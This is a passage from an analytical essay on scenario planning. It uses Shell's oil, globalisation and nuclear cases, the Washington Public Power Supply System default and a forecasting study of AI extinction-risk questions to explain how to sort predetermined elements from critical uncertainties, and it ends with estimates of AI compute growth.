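A signpost is useless if nobody responds to it. Weeks points out that the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway were clear warnings of mass-casualty terrorism. Two official panels in the late 1990s also told the US government to prepare for such threats, but American strategy still concentrated on regional wars until the attacks of September 2001. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to decide which organisation should monitor each signpost and to record what it must do when the event occurs.

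### When people act on the forecast

Predicting a flood at Benares does not change the river's course, but people who hear a forecast can act on it and make it false. Dewar and colleagues encourage organisations to do this through "shaping actions", which are intended to prevent an important assumption from failing or to make it fail. Anyone who calls an outcome predetermined, such as an oil shock or an AI race, may therefore be assuming that nobody will try to stop it.

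A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone who backs away from a wild animal in case it attacks, which may provoke the attack. Similarly, if consuming countries had believed Shell in 1972 and rushed to stockpile oil, they could have caused the shortage early.

Wack could reply that many things could not be done in the time available, such as introducing a new fuel before the 1980s. This argument is strong for supply but much weaker for demand, because a government can ration petrol within weeks. Shell's planners excluded early rationing only because they judged that governments would react too late.

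They were right, but they had judged what governments would choose, not what governments could do. Planners can separate the two by asking first whether anyone could prevent the outcome in time, and only then whether they would. If no action could work in time, the outcome is predetermined, however strongly people object to it. If an action could work but seems unlikely, the claim needs to be conditional on no one taking that action. Shell's claim would then have been that oil supplies would be disrupted in the 1970s unless the large consuming countries cut their use of oil first.

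## Choosing which open questions are critical

After planners remove the predetermined and conditional elements from their list, they may still have dozens of open questions, too many to vary in a handful of scenarios. Most are not critical, because their answers would not change the decision.

### Obvious and structured uncertainties

According to Wack, many companies build scenarios from obvious uncertainties, and their managers then ask, "So what! What do I do with scenarios?" The planners often give up, partly because they think the managers can't cope with uncertainty. Wack blamed the scenarios, which gave managers only "raw uncertainties", as Shell's 1971 set had.

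Whether Japan would react strongly to an oil shortage was a raw uncertainty. Shell's planners structured it by asking what would make Japan react. They concluded that the Japanese were especially anxious about losing imports, and would expect foreign oil companies to put their home countries first because Japanese companies would do the same. This generalises about a whole country, but managers could dispute it, look for evidence and judge which way Japan would lean.

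The planners also studied oil demand in each market, competition between fuels, the effect of high prices on each country's balance of payments, and refinery construction. Wack says they did this to find more predetermined elements and "get at the core of what remained uncertain". Chermack and Coons found the same link between predetermined elements and uncertainties in his papers.

Hinesight's *Foresight classics 2020 foresight characterizes uncertainty* compares critical uncertainty with "residual uncertainty", a strategist's term for what planners still cannot know after their analysis. If planners have not counted the refineries under construction, the number is a gap in their research that they could still fill, so it is not a critical uncertainty.

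### The value-of-information test

Even a well-understood uncertainty may not affect the decision. Planners can check by asking how much better the decision maker would do, on average, if they knew the answer in advance. Suppose a company must decide whether to build a factory, and demand for its product is equally likely to be high or low.

| | High demand | Low demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
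| Build | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose with perfect knowledge | 100 (build) | 0 (wait) | 50 |

Without the answer, the company should build, which is worth 20 on average. With the answer, it would build only when demand was going to be high, which is worth 50 on average. The company should therefore pay no more than the difference, 30, for the answer.

Now suppose the price of steel is just as uncertain, and will either raise or lower the payoff from building by 15. Building is worth 35 on average if steel is cheap and 5 if it is expensive. The company would build in both cases, so learning the price in advance is worth 0. The steel price affects profits, but it is not a critical uncertainty for this decision. It would become one if it could move the payoff by more than 20, because expensive steel would then make building worse than waiting.

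The value of an answer also depends on the odds. If the chance of high demand were 90%, building would be worth 84 on average and the answer only 6. The answer is worth most, 37.5, when the chance of high demand is 37.5%, because building and waiting are then worth the same on average. The most valuable question is therefore the one whose odds leave the options closest in value, even if those odds are not near 50%.

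An unlikely event can also be critical. If demand had a 95% chance of being high but low demand would cost the company 1,000, building would be worth 45 on average and knowing demand in advance would be worth 50. Weeks advises planners to include major events outside their usual assumptions among the critical uncertainties. By the test, they should do so when the event would do enough damage to outweigh its low probability.

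Planners can rarely buy a perfect answer. Suppose a market survey is right 80% of the time, whether demand is high or low. If it predicts high demand, building is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. If it predicts low demand, building is worth −28, so the company waits. The two predictions are equally likely, so the company makes 34 on average, compared with 20 if it builds without a survey. The survey is therefore worth 14. A survey that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because building would still be worth 4 after a prediction of low demand, so the company would build whatever the result.

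Van der Heijden would object to these odds because he thought probabilities were meaningless for events without precedent. But planners can use the test without exact odds. In the original example, they only need to know whether the chance of high demand is above or below 37.5%. If they can't tell, the question is critical, and studying what affects demand may give them grounds for an opinion.

The test also takes the list of options as given. Suppose an engineer designs a factory that can switch to another product, so that it makes 80 if demand is high and breaks even if demand is low. That factory is worth 40 on average, and learning about demand is then worth only 10. A new option can therefore make an uncertainty less critical. In Futurescreening's summary of Wack's papers, scenarios have to lead managers to new options, so planners should repeat the test when a new option appears.

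Different people in the same organisation can have different critical uncertainties. Shell's planners told its national companies that they could no longer share one basic strategy because the oil shock would affect each country so differently. The French government's reaction to a shortage might have decided what Shell Française should build, but it would have mattered much less to Shell's company in New Zealand.

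### The conditional-trees study of AI risk

Planners still have to think of the questions before they can test them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, tried to find the most informative questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

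Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. Most interviews covered three dates, and the researchers offered $1,000 for a question that turned out to be among the best. Even so, people tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events.

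The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions that someone could later settle. One expert worried that AI would take away many people's control over their own lives. The resulting question lists several ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. When the answer to a question seemed almost certain, they changed the question's threshold or dropped a condition.

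Eight superforecasters, who all put the chance of extinction below 1%, then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers made a shortlist from these quick judgements and from colleagues' guesses about how worried experts would answer. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts, who were more worried, answered some of the shortlisted questions.

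For each question, forecasters gave the chance of a "yes" and their estimate of extinction risk if the answer was yes. The researchers worked out how far each answer would move the estimate and weighted the two by their chances. If *p* is the present estimate and *q* is the estimate after an answer, the size of the move is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

They then divided the weighted average by its largest possible value, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The score is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. It ranges from 0%, for a question whose answer would not change the estimate, to 100%, for one whose answer would settle the matter.

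One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the lock-out event at 0.5%. If the event happened, the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10%, a move of 0.367 on the formula. If it didn't, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%, a move of 0.00015. The weighted average is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.002. Dividing that by the largest possible value, 0.0079, gives a score of 25%. The score is high because half of the forecaster's estimated extinction risk came from the 0.5% chance that the event would happen.

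The researchers compared their questions with ten popular AI questions from public forecasting sites. The table gives some of the superforecasters' average scores.

| Question | Origin | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI lock many people out of voting, their savings or other services by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
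| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence? | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Will an AI pass a particular version of the Turing test before 2030? | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
| Will AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own by 2030? | Interviews | 0.02% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

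The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. Most of the lock-out question's 3.55% comes from the one forecaster in the worked example, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. No difference between two questions was statistically significant. The shortlist was unreliable too. The question about AI systems buying things was picked at random from the low-ranked ones, yet the experts rated it second among the 2030 questions.

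The comparison also favoured the interviews, because the researchers, unlike the users of forecasting sites, were looking for informative questions. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 answers are known. In the meantime, the public can forecast four of the best questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus.

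The choice of scorers also matters, because *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a companion study, found that worried and sceptical participants mostly learned from different questions.

The study's main limitation for planners is that it measured changes in beliefs, not in decisions. Suppose a government would adopt a costly safeguard only if it thought the risk of extinction was above 1%. An answer that raised its estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% would score well but wouldn't change its decision. A government that put the risk at 17%, the experts' average, would adopt the safeguard even if an answer halved its estimate.

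McCaslin and colleagues treat their questions as a first stage. Next, they would ask forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and what those policies would cost. That work is still needed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are difficult to use directly for setting priorities or risk thresholds.

### Linked questions

So far the test has taken one question at a time, but Futurescreening's summary warns that in the real world "a single variable never moves alone". If two questions are linked, their separate values can be misleading.

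Two questions can overlap, so that answering both is worth less than the sum of their separate values. Suppose demand for the factory's product matches the state of the economy 80% of the time, high in a boom and low in a slump. Learning about the economy is then as useful as the 80% survey, and worth 14. Learning about demand is worth 30. Learning about both is also worth 30, not 44, because the economy affects the factory only through demand. If planners made these two questions the axes of a grid, two of the four scenarios, a boom with low demand and a slump with high demand, would have only a 10% chance each. They would do better to combine the two questions into one uncertainty and use the second axis for something else.

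Two questions can also be worth answering together even if neither is worth answering alone. Suppose the company sells to two countries, and each is equally likely to adopt either of two technical standards. The factory makes 100 if the countries choose the same standard and loses 60 if they choose different ones. Knowing one country's choice is worth 0 because the odds of a match stay even, but knowing both choices is worth 30. Planners who test one question at a time would drop both. To avoid this, they can check whether each question would matter if they also knew the answer to another.

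McCaslin and colleagues checked for such links by asking the superforecasters about four of the best questions together. Seven of the eight estimated the chance of each of the 16 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers, and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred. They thought the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

The separate answers in the earlier survey give a very different result. The average increases for the same four questions were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 times, which multiply to about 1,400. That would raise an average estimate of 0.25% to about 350%, which is impossible. A few extreme answers inflate these averages, but the events probably also overlap as evidence. If AI had already killed a million people, forecasters would learn less from news that developers had shut down a power-seeking system.

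Thinking through combinations may also change people's minds. Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates since the earlier survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether the exercise or events in the intervening months had caused the increases.

### Answers that arrive before the decision

"Now or later?" is one of the strategic questions that Hinesight lists, and the answer often determines how to treat an uncertainty. Suppose a company will learn next year whether demand is high, and waiting until then would cost it 10 in lost sales if it goes on to build. If high and low demand are equally likely, and it waits, it would make 90 if demand is high and 0 if it is low. That averages 45, compared with 20 from building now. It should build now only if the delay would cost more than 60.

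If the answer to a question will arrive before a decision is due, planners do not need separate scenarios for that decision. They can write down the choice that goes with each answer, assign someone to check, and wait. The question may still be critical for smaller decisions that must be made earlier, such as whether to reserve land for the factory. If the answer will come too late, the company has to choose without it, so the question belongs in the scenarios.

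The most informative questions may be the last to be answered. The experts in the conditional-trees study gave questions for 2050 to 2070 an average score of 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for questions for 2030. A minister who has to set AI policy in 2028 can't wait for the answers to either group. McCaslin and colleagues suggest looking for questions that can be answered sooner and would partly inform the later ones. In their example, knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would help forecast how many people climate change will kill or displace by 2100.

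Planners therefore need to know when each decision is due, which may be long before anyone needs the result. Suppose the company does not need its factory until 2032, but the builder's fixed-price offer expires in March and the demand figures come out in June. If the company could not afford to build at a higher price, it has to decide before it sees the figures, so demand goes back on the list of critical uncertainties.

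## What each kind of sorting mistake costs

Planners can sort an item wrongly in two ways. False certainty means treating an open question as settled. Every scenario then includes the same outcome for that question, so nobody tests the plan against a different one, and the organisation has no hedge to limit its losses if the expected outcome doesn't happen. False doubt means treating a settled matter as open. Planners then work on futures that cannot happen, and managers act late because they are waiting for an answer they could already have worked out.

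### Shell's "There Is No Alternative"

Shell's planners had been right to call the oil disruption predetermined, but two decades later they gave the same label to something much less certain. By then they produced a new set of global scenarios every three years. In one of the 1989 scenarios, as Wilkinson and Kupers summarise it, protectionism grew and countries managed trade through bilateral deals. The two 1992 scenarios differed on whether the world would embrace or resist the opening of economies and political systems. In "New Frontiers" countries embraced it and poor nations grew quickly, while in "Barricades" countries resisted it, national identity dominated politics, and global economic growth suffered.

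Three years later the planners dropped Barricades. They had decided that it suited only a very small part of the world, because globalisation, liberalisation and technology were "simply too strong to resist" (Shell, *Global Scenarios 1998-2020*, 1999). They called these forces TINA, for "There Is No Alternative". Climate Files' *1995 Shell Global Scenarios 1995-2020*, a collection of internal company documents, quotes the planners calling them "pre-determined".

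In both 1995 scenarios, the planners therefore assumed that countries would open up, and left open only which way of doing so would work best. "Just Do It!" favoured individualism and fast-moving companies, while "Da Wo" (Chinese for "Big Me") favoured trust and an active government. By 1998 the planners had decided that Just Do It! was the only successful response, and built the next two scenarios on it. In "The New Game", countries created international institutions to regulate the global market. In "People Power", richer and better-educated individuals made choices that weakened old institutions. At each step, the planners treated as settled a question they had left open three years before.

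The financial crises in Asia and Russia in 1997 and 1998 were some evidence against the premise of TINA ("There Is No Alternative"). Many people saw them as resistance to globalisation. Shell's planners blamed weak domestic institutions and expected the crises to produce reforms rather than "a return to barricades". They may have been right about the causes, but TINA included no quantity, threshold or date, so they could explain away almost any bad news.

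In late 1999, protesters against globalisation filled the streets of Seattle during a World Trade Organization meeting, and the trade talks broke down. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, attribute the breakdown to the protests and find them hard to reconcile with Shell's 1998 scenarios. Two of the three worked for Shell, so they had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. One of the scenarios, People Power, did include grassroots pressure groups, but those groups grew out of the wealth and choice that globalisation had brought.

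In Shell's next set of scenarios, summarised in *People and Connections* (2002), the planners concluded that TINA had not been "overturned". They now expected people to resist it with regulations, restraints and rules, and wanted to study its three forces separately. They were certain that communications would keep becoming more global, but said only that governments were "not likely" to stop relying on markets to set prices. By 2005 Shell once again had a scenario, "Flags", in which governments turned to protectionist measures.

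The planners should have separated communications technology from liberalisation in 1995. Nobody could easily withdraw a technology that millions of people already used, but any government could raise a tariff. Grouping the two under one name made liberalisation look as certain as technology, when it was at best a conditional element that depended on governments continuing to want it.

Shell has not published any loss from this mistake. But for six years its managers had no global scenario showing widespread resistance to open markets, so they could not use one to test their plans. A long-lived project approved in those years could have ended up operating in a world like the Flags scenario. This criticism does not rely much on hindsight, since Shell's own planners had described such worlds in 1989 and 1992. The failed meeting in Seattle is weaker evidence, because one failure did not show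 that liberalisation had stopped.

### Shell's nuclear venture with Gulf

Shell's purchase of half of Gulf's reactor business in 1973 began with a correct forecast. According to Jefferson, the January 1971 scenario book argued that higher oil prices would encourage the use of other fuels, especially coal but also nuclear energy. Oil prices then rose far more than the book allowed for. In November 1973, weeks after the price shock began, the new partnership, General Atomic, asked American regulators to transfer Gulf's reactor licences to it (General Atomic, 1973).

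The venture failed anyway. In June 1975 Shell's planners wrote that utilities had deferred or cancelled nuclear plants, and that alternative energy programmes were largely "empty words and paper tigers". In January 1976 they still expected nuclear power to supply almost half of all electricity by 1990, but they added a "nuclear disappointment" case. Shell withdrew its support for nuclear energy in 1978 because of the long lead times, and sold its share back to Gulf three years later.

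The Los Angeles Times' *Utility to Take Writeoff Tied to N-Plant Built by La Jolla Firm* (1986) reports that the reactor company had built only one commercial plant, whose owner was writing off up to $100 million and considering whether to close it. A nuclear advocate's blog post, Atomic Insights' *Shell Oil and Gas Company's Perspective on Energy Future*, claims that the company had orders for ten larger reactors and persuaded the customers to cancel them, and that Shell had invested several hundred million dollars. The post gives no source for these claims, so the investment figure is at best a rough guide.

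Expensive oil made nuclear power more attractive, but it did not settle whether this company could build this reactor at a price customers would pay. Planners who are right about a predetermined element still have to judge whether each of its supposed consequences is predetermined or uncertain.

It is less clear that Shell treated the success of nuclear power as settled. Only one of its four 1971 scenarios gave nuclear and coal a greatly increased share of energy supply. Shell may have bought the nuclear business as a hedge against expensive oil, in which case it made a bad investment but not necessarily a sorting mistake. Jefferson says some people saw clear warnings about nuclear lead times even in 1971. He wrote this about fifty years later and named nobody, so hindsight may have made the warnings seem clearer than they were.

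### Utilities that built for steady growth

American electricity companies lost much more by relying on steady growth in demand. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning body for the Pacific Northwest, has published a history of the most expensive case.

The region depended on dams along the Columbia River. By the mid-1950s it was clear that it would run out of good dam sites, and later forecasts put the date at about 1975. This limit was close to predetermined. In 1966 the head of the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold the dams' electricity, concluded that after 1975 the region would need at least a million kilowatts of new thermal capacity (coal or nuclear plants) every year. That conclusion held only if demand also kept growing, which the limit on dams did not guarantee.

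Forecasters expected demand to grow by nearly 5% a year far into the future, largely because it had grown at about that rate over the previous few years. Bonneville made the forecasts for many small utilities, which passed them to a regional committee. The committee combined them with other forecasts and reported the result back to Bonneville, so much of the apparent agreement between forecasters came from one source.

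In July 1976, 88 public utilities signed contracts to pay for two nuclear reactors, Plants 4 and 5 of the Washington Public Power Supply System. They promised to pay even if nobody finished the plants or needed the power. The Supply System estimated the cost at $2.366 billion. A month later, it raised that estimate by $540 million. It was already building three other reactors, and its estimate for all five rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. Time reported a similar increase, from $4.1 billion to $23.8 billion by 1982.

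By 1981 electricity use in the region was falling, and the Supply System was spending 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed on interest. It abandoned Plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. In April 1983 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco wrote in *Default for Washington Power?* that a rescue plan had little chance of final approval. Two months later Washington's highest court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal authority to sign the contracts.

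On 25 July 1983 the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds (The Christian Science Monitor, 1983). It was then the largest municipal default in American history. The Washington Supreme Court put the full cost of repayment, with interest, at about $7.2 billion. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. If that figure refers to the principal, they lost about $2 billion.

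Electricity customers paid for the other three reactors. Only Plant 2 opened, and it cost $3.2 billion instead of the planned $465 million. In 2020 Bonneville was still paying $87 million a year on the debt for the two unfinished reactors. Utilities elsewhere had also planned more reactors than they built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's count of cancelled proposals outside the Northwest reached 14 in 1974 and 26 in 1976.

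The demand forecast did not cause all of these losses. Builders started work before the designs were complete and had to redo some of it, interest rates reached record highs, and the court ruling released the utilities from their debt. If demand had grown as predicted, the plants would still have been very expensive, but customers would have needed the electricity.

Some people had rejected the forecast before the utilities signed. A January 1976 study for Seattle concluded that the city could meet its needs largely by using energy more efficiently, and the city council refused to join Plants 4 and 5. In July an engineering firm told Bonneville that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating it with new reactors. Bonneville withheld the report until October, after the utilities had signed. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council has an interest in telling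 this story, because the 1980 law that created it ranks conservation above nuclear power. But Seattle acted on its study at the time, so the case against the forecast was not made only in hindsight.

### Doubting what was already settled

The same utilities also doubted that people would use less electricity if its price rose steeply, though they could have foreseen it. Nobody in 1976 could say exactly how much less, but use was almost sure to fall, and the new plants were certain to raise prices if customers had to pay for them.

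The utilities assumed that electricity was so cheap that customers would not react to price increases. Bonneville's residential rate after its 1974 increase was about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, so one more cent would have roughly quadrupled it. The Seattle study predicted that people would cut back as prices rose. Four increases between late 1979 and late 1983 raised Bonneville's rates to more than six times their earlier level.

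Acting late was expensive. The Supply System sold its long-term bonds for Plants 4 and 5 between February 1977 and March 1981, starting more than a year after the Seattle study came out. Utilities that had accepted the study's point about prices in 1976 could have refused to sign, as Seattle did. The $2.25 billion is therefore the combined cost of wrongly treating customers' reactions as uncertain and growth as certain, and it can't be divided between the two mistakes.

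Ageing populations are a more familiar example. Roxburgh says in his McKinsey article that people generally ignore the effects of ageing on Social Security, the American public pension system, because those effects are far off. He gives no figure for the cost of waiting, but a simple calculation shows how it arises.

Suppose a pension fund will need an extra 100 million in 25 years to pay people who already work. If its investments earn 4% a year, it can collect 2.4 million at the end of each year. If it waits ten years to see whether the need is real, it has to collect 5 million a year for the remaining 15. In today's money the two plans cost the same, because the contributors could have invested the unpaid money themselves. But workers who retire during the first ten years pay nothing toward the extra 100 million, and those who remain pay twice as much each year. If they can't afford that,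 the fund has to cut pensions.

Uncertainty about life expectancy and investment returns affects whether the fund needs 90 million or 110 million. It doesn't justify collecting nothing, though the fund's managers might cite it to defend the delay.

Shell's 1974 scenarios may have involved false doubt too. Alongside a scenario of slow growth, the planners wrote "A New Belle Epoque", which looked back to the peace and prosperity of Europe before 1905. Jefferson recalls that Wack and Newland took it seriously, but most of the team saw little or no reason for such optimism. According to Cornelius and colleagues, by 1976 to 1978 the lowest growth rate people had expected before 1973 had become the highest they could hope for. Managers who prepared for the Belle Epoque would have wasted their effort. But two experienced planners disagreed with their colleagues, so slow growth was not clearly settled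 in 1974.

False doubt is harder to document than false certainty. An unfinished reactor is easy to see and its cost appears in someone's accounts, but a company that hesitates for three years may never work out what it lost. Wack thought false doubt was a serious danger. In Burt's summary, he argued that planning has to rely on best guesses unless it is based on the more predictable elements.

### When committing beats hedging

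How sure a planner needs to be depends on the loss from each mistake. Suppose a planner can either commit to a claim or hedge against its failure. Let *p* be the chance that the claim holds, *L*₁ the loss from committing if it fails, and *L*₂ the loss from hedging if it holds. Both losses are regrets, like those Shell's planners measured with their phantom scenarios.

- Committing loses *L*₁ if the claim fails, so its average loss is (1 − *p*)*L*₁.
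- Hedging loses *L*₂ if the claim holds, so its average loss is *pL*₂.

Committing is better when (1 − *p*)*L*₁ < *pL*₂. Adding *pL*₁ to both sides gives *L*₁ < *p*(*L*₁ + *L*₂), so the planner should commit when

*p* > *L*₁/(*L*₁ + *L*₂).

If committing wrongly would cost 90 and hedging needlessly would cost 10, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9.

| Chance that the claim holds | Average loss from committing | Average loss from hedging |
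|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 6 |
| 80% | 18 | 8 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 |

Roxburgh advises managers to base their plan on the scenario that seems most likely, with contingencies in case another one emerges. With only two outcomes, the more likely one has a chance above 50%, which is the right threshold only if the two mistakes do equal harm. If relying on a false claim loses 90 and hedging against a true one loses 10, the planner should prepare contingencies unless the claim is at least 90% certain.

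Overconfidence is especially harmful near a high threshold. When the officials in Friedman's survey gave a statement a 90% chance, they were right only about 60% of the time. A planner with the same habit would think committing and hedging were equally good, but would lose 36 on average by committing and only 6 by hedging.

The formula holds only if a hedge removes the whole loss when the claim fails, and few hedges do. If the planner would still lose 30 after hedging, committing risks only 60 more than hedging, and the threshold drops to 60/70, or about 0.86.

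Planners who cannot estimate both losses can use the formula to find how large *L*₂ would have to be to justify a commitment. Suppose the 88 utilities had been 80% sure that they would need Plants 4 and 5, and that the plants would have been worthless otherwise. With an estimated loss of $2.366 billion, they should have signed only if going without the plants when they were needed would have cost more than $2.366 billion × 0.2/0.8, or about $590 million. If they had been 95% sure, the threshold would have been about $125 million. An estimate of the damage from the shortages that Bonneville warned about would have let the utilities make this comparison.

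A bad outcome doesn't prove that planners sorted a claim wrongly. With losses of 90 and 10, a planner who is correctly 95% sure should commit, and will still lose 90 one time in twenty. To establish a mistake, critics have to show that evidence available at the time put the chance below the threshold. The Seattle study comes close to doing this for the Northwest, but Jefferson's account of the Gulf venture contains no comparable document. Famous failures also give a biased picture, because few people write about utilities that built for growth and then needed the plant.

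### How lead times and reversibility move the threshold

Cornelius and colleagues point out that a company that invests gives up the chance to learn something that would have changed its decision. They recommend combining scenarios with real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to act later. In the rough terms of the threshold formula, being able to undo a commitment lowers *L*₁, and being able to act quickly later lowers *L*₂.

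| Situation | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| The owner could sell an unwanted plant and recover 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| A planner who hedged could build a small plant quickly if needed | 90 | 5 | 0.95 |
| A planner who hedged would then wait eight years for a plant | 90 | 60 | 0.60 |

A long lead time can therefore be a reason to commit earlier, as in the pension example, where a late start doubles the yearly payments. But it also gives conditions more time to change before the investment starts to pay, which lowers *p*. Companies that order AI data centres years before they know what customers will want face both effects.

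The Northwest had a quick hedge. The Council notes that utilities could insulate buildings and make other savings faster than they could build reactors, and that this would have given them time to improve their forecasts. With such a hedge, *L*₂ is small and the threshold is high, so a 5% growth forecast needed to be very reliable before anyone signed an irreversible contract.

Two planners can agree on the chance of an event and still be right to sort it differently. Suppose a utility and a grid company both think there is an 80% chance that electricity demand in their region will be at least 20% higher in ten years. The utility is considering a reactor, with losses of 90 and 10 as before, so its threshold is 0.9. Because 80% is below that threshold, the utility should treat demand as a critical uncertainty and write a scenario in which the growth does not happen.

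The grid company is deciding whether to buy land for a power line. If it buys and demand doesn't grow, it can resell the land and lose only 10. If it waits and demand does grow, someone may have built on the route, and a detour would cost 40. The company can treat growth as predetermined for this decision if the probability of growth is above 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2.

If the two companies share one set of scenarios, they should let demand vary across them. When several decisions rely on a claim, it must meet the highest threshold any of them requires before planners fix it in every scenario. The grid company can still buy the land, with the low-demand scenario as a reminder that it might have to sell at a loss.

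## Sorting the growth of AI computing power

Electricity companies again have to judge forecasts of fast-growing demand, this time from data centres full of AI chips. The forecasts depend on "compute growth", the growth in the computing power that AI developers and their customers use. Planners can't classify compute growth as a whole as either predetermined or uncertain, because the term covers at least five questions: how much capacity the world's AI chips will have at the end of 2027, what technology companies will spend in 2027, how many calculations will go into training the largest model, how much capacity will exist in 2030, and which countries will have it.

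### Counting the chips

Most public figures on AI computing power come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts and press reports. It counts in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, and a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million around the start of 2026. Its *Data Insights* reports that the total grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, so it was probably about 25 million by mid-2026.

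The growth rate depends on the unit used. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated how many requests from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) the chips could serve at once, which depends on memory as well as arithmetic. By that measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year. A Russian account of his work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that the increase came mostly from one change of chip generation and that Epoch AI expects growth to slow. When the researchers ran a real model on one of the new chips, the chip reached only about half the estimated rate. The claims below use H100-equivalents.

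### Installed compute at the end of 2027

A cautious claim is that installed compute, the capacity of all the AI chips in operation, will be at least twice as large at the end of 2027 as in mid-2026. Much of that capacity is already installed, and chips stay in use for years. Total capacity grew roughly eightfold between mid-2024 and mid-2026, so retiring every chip from before mid-2024 would remove only about an eighth of the mid-2026 total.

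The rest depends on new sales. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. On these figures, sales in the second quarter of 2026 made up about 21% of all capacity sold by then. The table shows how much growth different levels of sales would produce over the next six quarters.

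| Sales after mid-2026 | Installed compute at the end of 2027 (mid-2026 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Half the rate of the second quarter of 2026 | 1.6 |
| The same rate | 2.3 |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year | 4.0 |

Installed compute would still double if sales dropped by a fifth and stayed there. If all the chips from before mid-2024 also went out of use, sales could drop by only a tenth for compute to still double.

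Sales have risen so far. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to late October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, doubled the capacity it shipped from one quarter to the next. If sales followed the trend until the end of March 2027 and then stopped, installed compute would still have doubled.

Chip makers also have to secure memory and packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory) well in advance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of memory contracts that run for several years. Nvidia expects to use $69 billion of this by January 2027 and $203 billion in the following twelve months. The contracts commit Nvidia to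 buying parts without obliging anyone to buy its chips, though Nvidia says that demand still exceeds supply.

A conflict over Taiwan is the most serious threat to the claim of a doubling. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) notes that TSMC makes the most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, and that no other company could replace its factories within a year. The claim therefore depends on TSMC delivering chips until at least spring 2027, or for longer if sales fall below the trend. By April, planners may be able to drop this condition.

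A quadrupling would require the trend to hold for all six quarters. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Chips that wait for buildings

Epoch AI counts chips sold, some of which may be in warehouses. Those chips don't count as installed compute until they are in a finished building with power.

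OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives a rough idea of the power they need. It had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so each needed about 1.1 kilowatts. At that rate, another 25 million would need about 28 GW. The United States received about 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. At the same share, the United States would need about 22 of the 28 GW.

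Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More Than a Year* (2026) counts building sites from satellite images. It finds 58 GW under construction in the United States, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. Some of the capacity under construction isn't for AI, but if only half of it opened by the end of 2027, that would still add 29 GW.

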